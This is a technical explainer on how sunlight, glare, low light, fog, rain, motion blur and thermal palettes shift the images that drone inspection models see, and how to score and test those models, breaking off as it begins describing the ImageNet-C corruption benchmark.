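# Weather, Lighting and Motion Blur in Drone and Field Inspection Models: How Images Shift, and How to Train and Test for It

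## Inspection models and the conditions they are trained on

Drone inspection means examining an asset or a field using images taken from a drone. Electricity companies use it to look for broken insulators, solar operators for overheated cells, bridge engineers for cracks and farmers for weeds. A single flight can produce far more images than people want to review, so a vision model, a neural network that takes an image and returns labels, often reviews them first. The network learns from example images that people have labelled by hand. Its performance depends a good deal on whether images from the next flight resemble those examples. Sun, fog, rain and camera movement can all change an image even when the asset has not changed.

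### From the flight to the defect report

Riss, Krátký and colleagues (2026) built a drone that inspects a transmission tower without a map of it, and they describe every step in *Autonomous Inspection of Power Line Insulators with UAV*. The operator supplies the tower's coordinates, its maximum height and width, and the coordinates of the neighbouring towers. The drone then flies a path around both sides of the tower while a small onboard neural network looks for insulators. These are the glass, porcelain or polymer bodies that keep the live wire away from the steel. When the network draws a box around an insulator, the software groups the laser-scanner points inside the box and fits a line through them to locate the insulator. The drone leaves its path, takes close-ups from computed viewpoints and resumes the circuit. On a real high-voltage tower, the mean position error was 0.16 m both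 horizontally and vertically.

*Deep Learning in Automated Power Line Inspection* (Faisal, Mecheter and colleagues, 2025), a review of 73 papers, describes the usual steps for turning close-ups into a repair list. Software corrects the images for noise, lighting and perspective, one model finds the components, another judges each component good or faulty, and the severity of the fault determines how soon a crew goes out. Some systems skip the component step and look for faults directly. In systems with both steps, a fault can be missed at either one. If the first model finds 90% of the insulators and the second finds 90% of the faults on the insulators it receives, together they find about 81% of the faults, assuming the two sets of misses are unrelated. In fog they probably are related, since the same haze covers both the insulator and its crack.

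### What the models return, and how to score it

Inspection models do one of a few tasks. Classification gives the whole image a single label, such as "faulty". Detection draws a box around each object and names it. Semantic segmentation labels every pixel, which suits cracks and encroaching vegetation because their outlines matter. Instance segmentation also separates touching objects of the same class. Pixel labels take much more human work than boxes.

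Suppose a test set contains 50 broken insulators. The model draws 48 boxes, and 40 of them each land on a different broken insulator. The result is 40 true positives (TP), 8 false positives (FP) and 10 false negatives (FN). These counts give four scores.

| Score | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: share of real defects that the model finds | TP / (TP + FN) | 40/50 = 0.80 |
| False negative rate: share that it misses | 1 − recall | 10/50 = 0.20 |
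| Precision: share of detections that are right | TP / (TP + FP) | 40/48 = 0.83 |
| False discovery rate: share of detections that are wrong | 1 − precision | 8/48 = 0.17 |

A detection counts as correct if the predicted box has a high enough intersection over union (IoU) with the true box. IoU is the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. *VATLD* (2020), a study of traffic-light detectors, gives 0.5 as the usual threshold. If the true box is 100 pixels square and the predicted box is the same size but 20 pixels too far to the right, the overlap is 8,000 pixels and the total area is 12,000, so the IoU is 0.67 and the detection counts. Sideways errors lower the IoU more when the object is narrow. For a box 20 pixels wide and 100 tall, an error of only 10 pixels reduces the IoU to 0.33, and the prediction is scored as both a false positive and a miss.

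A detector also attaches a confidence to each box, and the operator chooses how much confidence to demand. A lower demand usually buys recall at the cost of precision. Average precision (AP) sums up the whole trade-off as the area under the curve of precision p against recall r, and mean average precision (mAP) averages that over the N classes, as *Illicit item detection in X-ray images for security applications* (2023) sets out:

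AP = ∫₀¹ p(r) dr,  mAP = (1/N) Σᵢ APᵢ

An mAP figure means little without its IoU threshold. mAP50 accepts any box with an IoU of at least 0.5, while mAP50–95 averages over thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, so loose boxes lower the score. Neither metric gives the recall an operator will get in the field, because a working system runs at one confidence setting.

The common score for segmentation is mIoU, the IoU averaged over classes. For example, a crack might occupy 10,000 pixels in an image of one million, and the model might mark 8,000 pixels as crack, 6,000 of them correctly. The IoU is then 6,000/12,000 = 0.50 for the crack and 988,000/994,000 = 0.99 for the background. The mIoU is 0.75, which looks respectable even though the model missed two fifths of the crack.

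### Good weather in the training set

These models are trained on small image collections. Most of the studies that Faisal and colleagues reviewed used fewer than 5,000 images, and only 23% used public data. According to the review, fog, rain and darkness degrade visible-light images, blur from the drone's own motion makes small parts harder to find, and bad weather hampers aerial photography itself. Crews therefore probably fly mostly in good weather, which would skew the collections toward those conditions.

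Removing poor-quality images can increase the mismatch between the training data and the images a model receives in use. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) point out in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that discarding scans for noise or poor contrast creates such a mismatch, because the clinic will keep producing scans like them. An inspection team that deletes its blurred frames before training presumably creates the same problem.

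The bias is plainer in drone detection, a neighbouring field in which a camera on the ground looks for a drone in the sky. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* (2026) found that developers build and evaluate most of these systems in clear air. One benchmark it describes has 220 thermal sequences, with over 240,000 labelled boxes, and none of the sequences were filmed in adverse weather. Drone detection is a different task from drone inspection, so this proves nothing about insulator data, but the incentives to film on a clear day look much the same.

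Riss and colleagues trained the tower drone's detector on about 3,200 real images from several flights, with altered contrast, brightness and rotation, and tested it on images from another day. It scored an mAP50–95 of 0.17. They blame mainly fogged lenses and poor light, which the training images did not sufficiently cover. They compare this score with 0.81 in simulation, but that came from a separately trained model on simulated towers, so the gap does not measure the effect of weather. Both scores are for finding insulators, not defects. The drone still came within centimetres of the accuracy it needed in locating insulators, perhaps because a circling drone sees each one many times and does not need tight bounding boxes.

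### Distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and those it meets in use. To state it formally, let x be an image and y its correct label. P(x) describes how often each sort of image turns up, and P(y|x) how probable each label is once the image is given. The standard assumption is that the first changes and the second does not:

P_train(x) ≠ P_use(x),  P_train(y|x) = P_use(y|x)

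Statisticians call this covariate shift. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a model that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons. The categories are the same, but the images look different. The shift can also be less complete. *A Primer on Domain Adaptation* (2020) describes covariate shift as training examples drawn in the wrong proportions, which fits a team that has fog in 5% of its training images but in 40% of the images it takes during the season.

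This shift would not hurt a model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly, because the right answer for each image is the same as before. *Shift Happens* (2021) points out that any classifier short of that ideal can do worse when P(x) changes. A real network fits best where its training images were plentiful, and its errors on rare kinds of image add little to its total error until those kinds become common. One remedy is to weight each training example by P_use(x)/P_train(x), so that each foggy image counts 0.40/0.05 = 8 times and each clear one about 0.63 times. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) recommends this when the model is too constrained to fit well everywhere. But if the training set has no fog, the ratio's denominator is zero for foggy images and there are none to reweight. Castro and colleagues state that nothing guarantees performance on kinds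 of variation that the training data lack.

Blur can also break the assumption that P(y|x) stays fixed. In sharp photographs, a smooth grey patch of concrete is nearly always sound. With enough blur, cracked concrete produces the same smooth grey patch, so a crack is now more likely given the same pixels. Castro and colleagues deal with this by adding a third quantity, Z, the physical reality that the image measures imperfectly. They use "acquisition shift" for a change in P(X|Z), how the instrument renders the same reality, and "manifestation shift" for a change in P(Z|Y), how a given disease shows in the body. They designed the scheme for medical imaging, and applying it to fog and insulators is an inference, but it separates problems that the covariate-shift formula treats as one.

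### Unfamiliar, lost and changed evidence

A crack beside a hard shadow in low sun is still in the image, and an inspector would see it, but the model fails because its training data contained few such shadows. This is *unfamiliar evidence*, and more training data can help if the new images include such shadows. Kendall and Gal (2017), in *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, call the corresponding uncertainty epistemic, which means it is about the model itself and enough data will remove it.

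When a drone flies fast in dim light, motion blur can smear a hairline crack into the surrounding concrete until its contrast falls below the sensor's noise. Images of a cracked wall and a sound one are then practically the same, and no number of them will teach a model to tell the walls apart. Kendall and Gal name sensor noise and motion noise as sources of this "aleatoric" uncertainty, which more data of the same kind cannot reduce. At best, training can teach the model to assign low confidence to such images, so that someone flies the wall again, more slowly or with a shorter exposure. But Kendall and Gal also found that an estimate of image noise alone does not identify inputs unlike the training data, so a model that correctly flags a blurred frame may still make confident, wrong predictions in weather it was not trained on.

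In other cases the camera records accurately, but the object itself has changed. A solar hotspot, a patch of a panel that a fault has heated, cools at dusk, so a thermal camera records a cell hardly warmer than its neighbours. Power lines probably behave similarly, since infrared inspection relies on the heat that excess current produces in a faulty part. Training on dusk images helps only to the extent that some temperature difference remains. Castro and colleagues hold that manifestation shift, the nearest medical equivalent, cannot be corrected without strong assumptions about how the appearance changed. An inspector can more easily fly at another hour.

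The same weather can fall under more than one of these headings. Thin fog leaves a tower visible in an unfamiliar grey but erases the four pixels that showed a missing pin. The fogged lenses in the tower experiment are similarly ambiguous. Riss and colleagues point to a lack of variety in the training set, which treats the evidence as unfamiliar, but a fogged lens also destroys detail, and a single mAP cannot separate the two effects. A practical check is to show the degraded images to an experienced inspector who has not seen the clear ones. If the inspector finds the defects, the evidence is there and more training is worth trying. If not, the case for more training is weak, although it could still help because a network may use contrast too faint for the eye.

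### Why an average score hides the problem

A model can fail badly in one condition and still post a good overall score. Recall shows why with simple arithmetic. Let w_c be the share of all real defects that appear under condition c, and R_c the recall there. Then

overall recall = Σ_c w_c × R_c

The identity is exact as long as the shares are fractions of defects, not images. A model with a recall of 0.90 in clear air and 0.50 in fog has an overall recall of 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.88 on a test set where 5% of the defects are in fog, barely below its clear-air recall. Over a season where 40% of the defects are in fog, its recall is 0.60 × 0.90 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.74. The same model then misses 26 of every 100 defects instead of 12.

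Progress is just as easy to miss in the average. Raising fog recall from 0.50 to 0.70 would be a large gain for anyone working in fog, but on the test set with 5% fog images, it raises overall recall only from 0.88 to 0.89, a difference most readers of a results table would attribute to chance.

Worse, choosing a model by its average recall can mean choosing the wrong one. A second model might find 0.87 of defects in clear air and 0.75 in fog. Its recall on the mostly clear test set would be 0.86, below the original model's 0.88, but in the foggy season it would be 0.82 against 0.74. Anyone choosing between the two needs the recall for each condition and the share of each condition expected in use. Those shares have to come from the operator's own records and from the written list of conditions in which the system is meant to work (its operational design domain). mAP cannot be reweighted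 in this way, because it is calculated by ranking detections from all conditions together by confidence. A published mAP on mixed weather therefore cannot be converted into the figure for a wetter year.

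## How light, weather and camera motion change an image

The time of day changes the sunlight that reaches an asset, fog changes the light travelling from the asset to the drone's camera, and flight changes how the moving sensor collects it. The physics at each step largely determines whether a disturbance makes the evidence of a defect unfamiliar to the model, destroys that evidence, or changes the asset itself before the camera records it.

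### Sunlight, shade and colour

An outdoor surface receives direct light from the sun and diffuse light from the rest of the sky. For a matt surface, the brightness B that the camera records is roughly

B ∝ ρ × (S × E_sun × cos θ + E_sky)

Here ρ is the share of light that the surface reflects, E_sun and E_sky are the strengths of the two sources, and θ is the angle between the sun's rays and a line perpendicular to the surface. S is 1 in sunlight and 0 in shadow. An inspector mostly cares about ρ, because stains, corrosion and weeds change it, but a pixel records only the product of ρ and the incoming light. Suppose the sun supplies 80 units of light and the sky 20. Pale concrete that reflects 40% of the light has a brightness of 8 in shadow, and a dark stain that reflects 8% has the same brightness in full sun. A model can therefore separate shadow from stain only by outline and surroundings.

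Shadows also move and stretch. A bracket standing 10 cm above a flat roof casts a 6 cm shadow when the sun is 60° above the horizon and a 37 cm shadow when it is at 15°. *Context-Aware Fusion of RGB and Thermal Imagery for Traffic Monitoring*, a study of road cameras, compares images of one street in the afternoon and at dusk. A person can easily label the cars in both images, but large shadows and reflections badly disturb segmentation algorithms. By the inspector's test from the previous section, most shadows are therefore unfamiliar evidence.

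An overcast sky removes the sun term from the formula, and with it most of the shading that makes a shallow dent visible. A dent with the same ρ as its surroundings may then disappear, even though a low sun would bring it out.

Crop surveys are mostly timed to avoid long shadows. In simulations of an orchard seen from above, *Retrieving the chlorophyll content of individual apple trees* found that the shaded share of the canopy fell towards noon and rose again afterwards. *Evapotranspiration Estimation with Small UAVs in Precision Agriculture* reports that pilots usually fly at noon under a clear sky to limit shading. The resulting images are cleaner, but they include few examples of long shadows for training a model.

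Shade changes colour as well as brightness, because shaded ground is lit mainly by blue sky. *Spectral Skyline Separation* compared ultraviolet with green light from 61 samples of ground objects. Stones and gravel in shadow reflected a high proportion of ultraviolet, while every material in direct sun reflected relatively more green. Ordinary drone cameras record blue instead of ultraviolet, but shade should similarly make their images bluer. Automatic white balance usually applies one colour correction to the whole frame, so it cannot suit both the sunlit and shaded parts of a field. The same plant would then appear in two colours, which could be a problem for a weed model that relies on small differences in green.

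### Glare

*Automatic Hotspot and Sun Glint Detection in UAV Multispectral Images* (Ortega-Terol, Hernandez-Lopez and colleagues, 2017) describes two bright patches that the sun can produce in a drone image. Sun glint appears where water, glass, metal or another mirror-like surface reflects the sun into the lens. The other patch surrounds the point where the drone's own shadow would fall. The ground there looks brighter because a camera looking along the sun's rays sees objects but not the shadows behind them. Remote-sensing specialists call this patch a hotspot, but it is unrelated to the hotspot of an overheated solar cell.

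If the camera points straight down at level ground and the sun's elevation is α, both patches lie at an angle of 90° − α from the centre of the view. They can enter the frame when

α > 90° − (field of view / 2)

A camera pointing straight down with a 60° field of view picks up glare only when the sun is more than 60° above the horizon, which never happens at latitudes above about 53°. Closer to the equator, flying at noon gives the shortest shadows but the greatest risk of glare.

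The rule fails for tilted surfaces, because tilting a mirror turns the reflected ray by twice the tilt. When the sun is 30° above the horizon, a level pond reflects it 60° away from the vertical, well outside the frame. A solar panel tilted 30° towards the sun reflects it straight up, into the lens of a drone overhead. Solar inspectors therefore have to work out the angle for their own rows of panels.

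Glare that saturates the sensor hides whatever lies under it, but other images in the survey may still show the hidden area. Ortega-Terol and colleagues compute where the glare will fall in an image from the time, the drone's position and the camera's orientation, with errors of about 10 pixels at a ground sampling distance of 5 cm. They mask a square of 50 by 50 pixels, which is 2.5 m on each side on the ground, and fill the gap from neighbouring images, which overlap by 70%. A single close-up of an insulator can't be repaired this way because there are no overlapping images to draw from.

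### Limited range and automatic exposure

A sensor can record only a limited ratio between the brightest and darkest parts of a scene, called its dynamic range. Anything brighter than the top of the range gets the maximum value, 255 in an ordinary 8-bit image, so differences within that area are lost. At the dark end, several shades are recorded as only a few grey levels, and noise hides the remaining differences.

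Automatic exposure often puts the asset at one of these ends, because the camera sets exposure for the whole frame. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated UAV-based Wind Turbine Blade Inspection*, measured this on working turbines. With the camera's own settings, the mean grey value was 25 on the underexposed blade surface and 246 on the overexposed one. Lower surfaces were typically underexposed and upper surfaces overexposed. Their method uses a laser scanner to find the part of the blade nearest the drone, measures the brightness of a circle around it in the image, and adjusts the exposure one step at a time. This changed the means to 133 and 151.

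Shi and colleagues measure detail by the standard deviation of the grey values, which rose from 2.5 to 7.9 on the dark surface and from 5.5 to 10.3 on the bright one. The rise on the dark surface is weak evidence of more detail, since brightening an image spreads out its noise along with its grey values. The bright surface provides better evidence because its grey values spread out even as the image became darker, as expected when an image recovers from saturation. The standard deviation doesn't measure how many defects can be detected, so the benefit to a crack detector remains an inference. When the sunlight changed quickly, the adjustment lagged and a few consecutive frames came out too bright or too dark.

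### Low light and shot noise

Light arrives as photons, and they arrive at random. If a pixel should receive N photons on average during an exposure, the actual count varies from one exposure to the next with a standard deviation of √N. This is shot noise, which *Physics-based Noise Modeling for Extreme Low-light Photography* (2021) describes as unavoidable even with a perfect sensor. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is therefore

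SNR = N / √N = √N

Four times the light only doubles the ratio. Goesele, Andersen and colleagues (2025), in *Imaging for All-Day Wearable Smart Glasses*, use a rule of thumb that an image becomes acceptable at an SNR of 10 and excellent at 40. These levels need 100 and 1,600 photons per pixel. Their study concerns cameras worn on the head, but its estimate of the photon count applies to any camera:

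N = k × E × T × p² / F²

E is the illumination in lux, T the exposure time, p the width of a pixel and F the lens's f-number. The constant k is about 1.65 × 10¹⁴ for a green pixel imaging a mid-grey surface. This value is based on a perfect lens and indoor lamps, so it gives an optimistic and approximate figure for a drone.

A camera with an f/2.8 lens, pixels 2.4 micrometres wide and an exposure of 1/1000 s collects about 6,000 photons per pixel in sunshine of 50,000 lux, which gives a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) of 78. At 50 lux, a level daylight falls to after sunset, the same camera collects six photons per pixel and the SNR is 2.5.

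Real sensors are worse, because the electronics add read noise when they measure the charge in each pixel. *Exposure-Referred Signal-to-Noise Ratio for Digital Image Sensors* (2021) gives the combined ratio for one exposure as

SNR = N / √(N + σ²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the read noise. A σ of 3 makes almost no difference to 6,000 photons, but it cuts the ratio for six photons from 2.5 to 1.5.

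Raising a camera's gain, or ISO, brightens a dark image without collecting more light. It still helps a little, because most read noise enters after the amplifier and is therefore smaller relative to the amplified signal (*Towards Spatially-Varying Gain and Binning*, 2025). Shot noise is already in the signal, so the amplifier boosts it too. Higher gain also saturates bright pixels sooner, so a lamp at a dark substation would saturate while the insulators beside it stayed noisy.

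Whether a defect can be detected depends on its size as well as on the light. Suppose a crack is one pixel wide and 10% darker than the concrete around it, in an image with 100 photons per pixel. The crack removes 10 photons from each pixel, and the noise is also about 10, so no single pixel reveals it. If the crack runs for 100 pixels, averaging along it reduces the noise tenfold and makes the crack visible. A network unfamiliar with noisy images may miss it, but one trained on them could learn to do this averaging. Training can't recover an isolated pinhole of the same contrast, because it has no neighboring defect pixels to average.

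### Haze and fog

Fog droplets scatter some of the light from the asset out of the camera's view, and they scatter daylight into it. The standard model, Koschmieder's law, describes both effects at each pixel:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t),  t = exp(−β × d)

I is the foggy image and J is the clear one. A is the atmospheric light, the colour of fog so thick that nothing shows through. The transmission t is the share of the asset's light that gets through the fog, d is the distance to the asset, and β measures how dense the fog is.

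Weather reports give visibility V instead of β. One common convention defines visibility as the distance at which t has fallen to 2%, and since −ln(0.02) is 3.912, this gives β = 3.912 / V. *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* (2026) uses a threshold of 5%, which gives β ≈ 3.0 / V. The choice matters when comparing studies, as the transmission at a stated visibility of 500 m shows:

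| Distance to the asset | t with the 2% threshold | t with the 5% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| 20 m | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| 100 m | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| 300 m | 0.10 | 0.17 |

Under either convention, this fog hardly affects a close-up from 5 m but removes about half the light from an object at 100 m. A drone beside an insulator can therefore take usable images in fog that would prevent a ground camera from finding a drone several hundred metres away. Fog results from drone detection apply to close inspection only if the distances match.

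When a crack and the surface beside it are at the same distance, the atmospheric light adds equally to both, so the difference between them is multiplied by t. Suppose the surface has a value of 80, the crack 60 and the fog 200. With the 2% threshold, the surface and crack values become 85 and 65 from 5 m away, and 145 and 136 from 100 m. At 100 m the difference has fallen from 20 to 9, and the brighter pixels carry more shot noise. If pixel values are proportional to photon counts and the exposure stays the same, the crack's signal-to-noise ratio falls to about 34% of its clear-air value. Stretching the contrast afterwards restores the difference of 20 but increases the noise by the same factor.

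When the subject is close, fog mostly makes the image unfamiliar to the model rather than removing detail, and much of the change is in the background. An insulator 5 m away looks almost normal, while the hillside 300 m behind it fades to grey. At long range, fine detail is lost in the noise.

The model is popular for adding artificial fog to clear photographs, as corruption benchmarks do, because it is simple, but it relies on several assumptions. *DehazeNeRF* (2023) lists them: each ray scatters only once, the droplets absorb very little light, and both the fog and its light are uniform. The formula therefore omits the repeated scattering that softens edges in dense fog. *Haze Visibility Enhancement* (2016) adds that β is the same for every colour because the droplets are larger than the wavelength of light, which is why the veil is usually grey. *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with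 Synthetic Data* (2017) notes that A is generally constant only by day. At night, a drone's own lamp breaks this assumption by lighting the nearest droplets most strongly. Simulating fog also requires the distance to every pixel, and an error in that distance puts the wrong amount of fog on thin objects such as wires.

Fog can stop an inspection before image quality matters. Shi and colleagues recorded two failures in 120 attempts to locate turbine blades by laser scanner, and heavy fog caused one of them.

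### Rain, drops on the lens, wet surfaces and snow

A falling raindrop appears as a streak because it moves during the exposure. A drop a few millimetres across can fall at 8 m/s, which makes a streak 8 mm long in 1/1000 s and 13 cm long in 1/60 s. Long streaks are faint because the drop covers each pixel for only part of the exposure. Streaks change position between frames, as *Context-Aware Fusion of RGB and Thermal Imagery for Traffic Monitoring* points out, so a second frame will often show what the first one hid. In a single image, the brightest streaks hide only a few pixels. The fainter ones leave the scene visible but add a pattern that is unfamiliar to a model trained on dry-weather images.

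A drop on the lens is worse for inspection. It is too close to be in focus and bends the light passing through it, so it smears a patch of the image. The patch stays in the same place in every frame until the drop moves or someone wipes the glass. Detail behind the drop is lost, although a drone that circles its target may capture the same part of the asset through a clean area of the lens. Condensation, as on the fogged lenses in the transmission-tower experiment, smears the whole image.

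Rain also changes how the asset itself looks. A film of water darkens concrete and soil and adds glare to surfaces that are matt when dry. A crack may hold water after the surface around it has dried, making it look darker and wider than usual. The camera records this change accurately, and the change sometimes helps the inspector. *Context-Aware Fusion of RGB and Thermal Imagery for Traffic Monitoring* calls reflections from moisture and shiny surfaces an unsolved problem for segmentation.

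Weather changes an inspected object most when snow covers it. A visible-light camera cannot capture cracks in a panel under 5 cm of snow at any exposure setting. Thin or patchy snow leaves some of the surface visible but adds bright edges, and a large white area can cause automatic exposure to make everything else too dark.

### Motion blur

While the shutter is open, a moving camera spreads each point of the scene along a line. For a drone that flies parallel to the surface, the length of that line in pixels is

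blur length = speed × exposure time / ground sampling distance

At 5 m/s, an exposure of 1/1000 s and a ground sampling distance of 1 mm, the drone moves 5 mm and the blur is 5 pixels long. *Minimum time trajectory generation for surveying using UAVs* (2022) rearranges this calculation to set a speed limit from the blur a survey can tolerate. If the limit is one pixel, this drone may fly at only 1 m/s. *Enhanced Cooperative Perception for Autonomous Vehicles Using Imperfect Communication* (2024) gives an equivalent formula for road vehicles, speed × exposure × focal length / (distance × pixel size). Nearby parts blur more because, at half the distance, each pixel covers half the length of surface, so the same movement crosses twice as many pixels. *Recent Progress in Image Deblurring* (2014) illustrates this with flowers at different depths. In an inspection image, a bracket close to the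 lens can blur while the tower behind it stays fairly sharp.

Rotation adds a second part:

rotational blur ≈ angular speed × exposure time × focal length in pixels

The angular speed must be in radians per second. Twenty degrees per second is 0.35 radians per second, so with a focal length of 8,000 pixels and an exposure of 1/1000 s the blur is about 2.8 pixels. Distance does not appear in the formula, and *Sensor-aided block matching algorithm for translational motion estimation through a depth map* (2020) confirms that the shift depends only on focal length and rotation angle, as long as the lens is not very wide. The two parts of the blur add as vectors. In this example the total is 7.8 pixels if they point the same way, 5.7 if they are at right angles and 2.2 if they point in opposite directions.

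Whether rotation or translation causes more blur depends on the flight. *Fast Motion Deblurring for Feature Detection and Matching Using Inertial Measurements* (2018) treats rotation as usually the main cause of motion blur and ignores translation. That suits a hovering drone or a distant subject. At 5 m/s and 8 m from the surface (the distance in the example above), a camera would have to turn at 36° per second for rotation to blur the image as much as forward flight does. At 80 m, 3.6° per second would be enough.

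Wind can blur images by making the drone rotate. *Autonomous visual inspection of large-scale infrastructures using aerial robots* (2019) describes a turbine inspection in which gusts and turbulence around the structure made the drone roll and pitch so much that its rigidly mounted camera recorded heavily blurred video. The paper concludes that the camera needed a gimbal, a motorised mount that holds it steady. A gimbal removes much of the blur caused by rotation, but not the blur caused by forward flight.

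### Why blur erases fine detail

Blur at a constant speed replaces each pixel with the average of the pixels along the blur line. Imagine stripes that repeat every 5 pixels, crossed by a blur 5 pixels long. Each average covers exactly one light and one dark stripe, so every pixel receives the same grey and the stripes are gone. In general, a blur of b pixels multiplies the contrast of a pattern with u cycles per pixel by

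H(u) = sin(π × b × u) / (π × b × u)

This frequency response is zero at u = 1/b, 2/b, 3/b and so on. With a 5-pixel blur, stripes that repeat every 20 pixels keep 90% of their contrast, and those that repeat every 10 pixels keep 64%. Stripes that repeat every 5 pixels disappear. Those that repeat every 4 pixels keep 18%, but with light and dark swapped. Sharpening can boost a weakened pattern, along with its noise, but it cannot recover one that the blur has removed. Software that fills in a missing pattern has to estimate it from other images.

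Motion blur fades a crack most when the crack lies across the direction of motion. With a 5-pixel blur, a one-pixel-wide crack in that position spreads over five pixels and keeps a fifth of its contrast, while a crack that runs along the direction of motion keeps nearly all of its contrast. A bridge survey flown in one direction can therefore find the cracks that run along the flight path and miss those that cross it.

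Blur thus destroys some evidence and makes the rest unfamiliar to a network trained on sharp images. *Rank-Aware Quantile Activation for Motion-Robust Crop Segmentation in UAV Imagery* (Kiran, Danda and colleagues, 2026) simulated a drone that moves and turns during the exposure, which smears the edge of the frame differently from the centre. A network trained on sharp images had an mIoU of 0.356 on sharp images and 0.126 at the third of five blur settings. The same type of network, trained on blurred images as well, reached 0.288 at that setting. Much of the evidence was evidently still in the blurred images, but the first network could not use it. At the fourth setting the first network scored 0.115 and the second 0.204, so the second also got worse as the blur grew.

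Kiran and colleagues equate the third setting with flight at 5 to 10 m/s and an exposure of 1/500 s, during which the drone travels 10 to 20 mm. Forward motion alone would blur an image by several pixels only if each pixel covered a few millimetres of ground, so at coarser resolutions any heavy blur has to come from rotation. The scores show how strong blur affects a segmentation network, but they are a poor guide to how much a particular flight speed would reduce performance.

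*Overcome the Fear Of Missing Out* (2023) reports that motion blur in weed mapping makes the shape and size of plants ambiguous and raises the model's aleatoric uncertainty. The paper's system slows the drone when that uncertainty rises.

### Rolling shutter

Many cameras start and finish the exposure row by row, and reading a full frame may take around 20 ms. A drone flying at 5 m/s moves 100 mm between the first row and the last, or 100 pixels at 1 mm per pixel. If the motion is sideways and the image has 4,000 rows, vertical posts lean by about 1.4°. Motion along the columns stretches or squeezes the image, and vibration makes straight edges wavy.

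A shorter exposure sharpens each row but does not remove rolling-shutter distortion, because the delay between rows stays the same. Most of the detail remains but is slightly displaced, so the model sees unfamiliar shapes. This matters most when the defect is itself a change in shape, such as a bent crossarm or a leaning pole. A global shutter avoids the problem by exposing every row at once.

### Dusk and flight speed together

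The light collected and the blur length both increase in proportion to exposure time, so changing exposure time alone cannot reduce both noise and blur. The table applies the formulas above to the same example camera, flying at 5 m/s with a ground sampling distance of 1 mm. It leaves out read noise and rotation.

| Light | SNR at 1/1000 s (5 pixels of blur) | Exposure needed for an SNR of 10 | Blur at that exposure |
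|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 lux | 78 | 1/60,000 s | 0.1 pixels |
| 5,000 lux | 25 | 1/6,000 s | 0.8 pixels |
| 500 lux | 7.8 | 1/600 s | 8 pixels |
| 50 lux | 2.5 | 1/60 s | 83 pixels |

In full sun, this pilot has enough light to shorten the exposure until blur is negligible. At 50 lux, an exposure long enough for acceptable noise produces 83 pixels of blur. Raising the gain instead keeps the blur at 5 pixels but leaves the SNR near 2.5. Flying at 0.3 m/s would keep the blur at 5 pixels even with the long exposure, but the survey would take almost 17 times as long. A lens with a wider aperture or a lamp on the drone would also help, since either would bring more light to the sensor without a longer exposure.

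Goesele and colleagues found the same trade-off between blur and noise in head-worn cameras. Under typical office light of 500 lux, more than half the images would be either blurred or too noisy, while images taken in bright sun would nearly always be good. The trade-off also applies to drones, but the proportions do not, because people turn their heads faster than a good gimbal lets a camera turn.

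Martínez-Meroño, Freire-García and colleagues (2025), in *Shutter Speed Influences the Capability of a Low-Cost Multispectral Sensor*, measured how much cloud alone changes the usable shutter speeds. They photographed turf from 1 m above with a crop-monitoring camera, using ten shutter speeds from 1 s to 1/1000 s, on sunny and cloudy days. For the green band, the longest exposure that still gave stable readings was between 1/60 and 1/90 s in sun and between 1/8 and 1/15 s under heavy cloud. At 1/1000 s under heavy cloud, the image was so dark that the software could not find the calibration panel. No fixed shutter speed suits every sky, and a camera left on automatic will lengthen the exposure as clouds arrive. The camera in this experiment was stationary, but a drone flying at 5 m/s would travel 33 cm during a 1/15 s exposure.

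Blur and noise are therefore likely to occur with low sun and long shadows, so a test that adds blur to a bright noon photograph reproduces only one of the effects of dusk.

### Thermal cameras

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects emit, so darkness and visible shadows affect them less. A radiometric camera stores a temperature for every pixel, but people and many models use a coloured picture made from those temperatures, and this conversion can introduce a different shift. Lysyi, Sachenko and colleagues (2025) point out in *Method of UAV Inspection of Photovoltaic Modules* that the picture depends on the palette and on automatic gain control, and that models trained with one setting often do poorly with another.

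Automatic gain control fits the range of temperatures in the frame to the available grey levels. With simple linear scaling, a frame that runs from 30 to 55 °C has 25 degrees spread over 255 steps, so a solar cell 10 degrees hotter than its neighbours appears 102 steps brighter. If the drone tilts and the frame includes cold sky and a hot roof, the range may be 100 degrees, and the same cell appears only about 26 steps brighter although its temperature has not changed. The palette then turns each step into a colour. In a white-hot palette, hotter always means brighter, but a rainbow palette runs through several hues, so a model trained to detect hot spots as white will not find white spots there.

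If a thermal image file keeps the temperature readings, a change of temperature range or palette only makes the picture look unfamiliar, and software can redraw it with fixed limits and a single palette. If the operator saved only the coloured picture, temperatures outside the chosen range are lost, like the bright detail in an overexposed photograph.

Lysyi and colleagues trained their network to ignore the palette by drawing each temperature map in four palettes and penalising differences between the network's internal representations of the four versions. On a public set of solar-panel faults, this raised mAP50 from 0.846 to 0.892 for a model that combined thermal and visible images. The comparison did not include a palette absent from training, so it does not establish that the detector would work with a new camera. For cameras that provide temperatures, feeding them directly to the network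 would avoid the need for a palette.

Glare also appears in infrared images. Examples from Lysyi and colleagues include sun reflections that form small, intense spots like those of an overheated cell, and warm patterns reflected from structures overhead. Their system correctly rejected the examples shown. Such reflections can make a sound panel look faulty, so they are more likely to reduce precision than recall. A reflection moves across the glass when the drone changes its viewpoint, but a faulty cell stays in place, so a second image from another angle can often distinguish them.

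## Tests on artificially degraded images

A flight at dusk differs from one at noon in light, shutter speed, wind and often the stretch of wall it covers. If the model finds fewer cracks at dusk, the pilot can't tell which difference caused the loss. A corruption test isolates one cause by adding a disturbance, such as fog or blur, to every image in a labelled test set and scoring the model on the clean and degraded versions. The assets, viewpoints and labels stay the same, so the disturbance explains the change in the score.

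### ImageNet-C and its error measure

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned this method into a standard benchmark called ImageNet-C. They degraded the validation photographs of ImageNet, a collection used to teach networks to name the main object in a picture. Their 15 corruptions fall into four families:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
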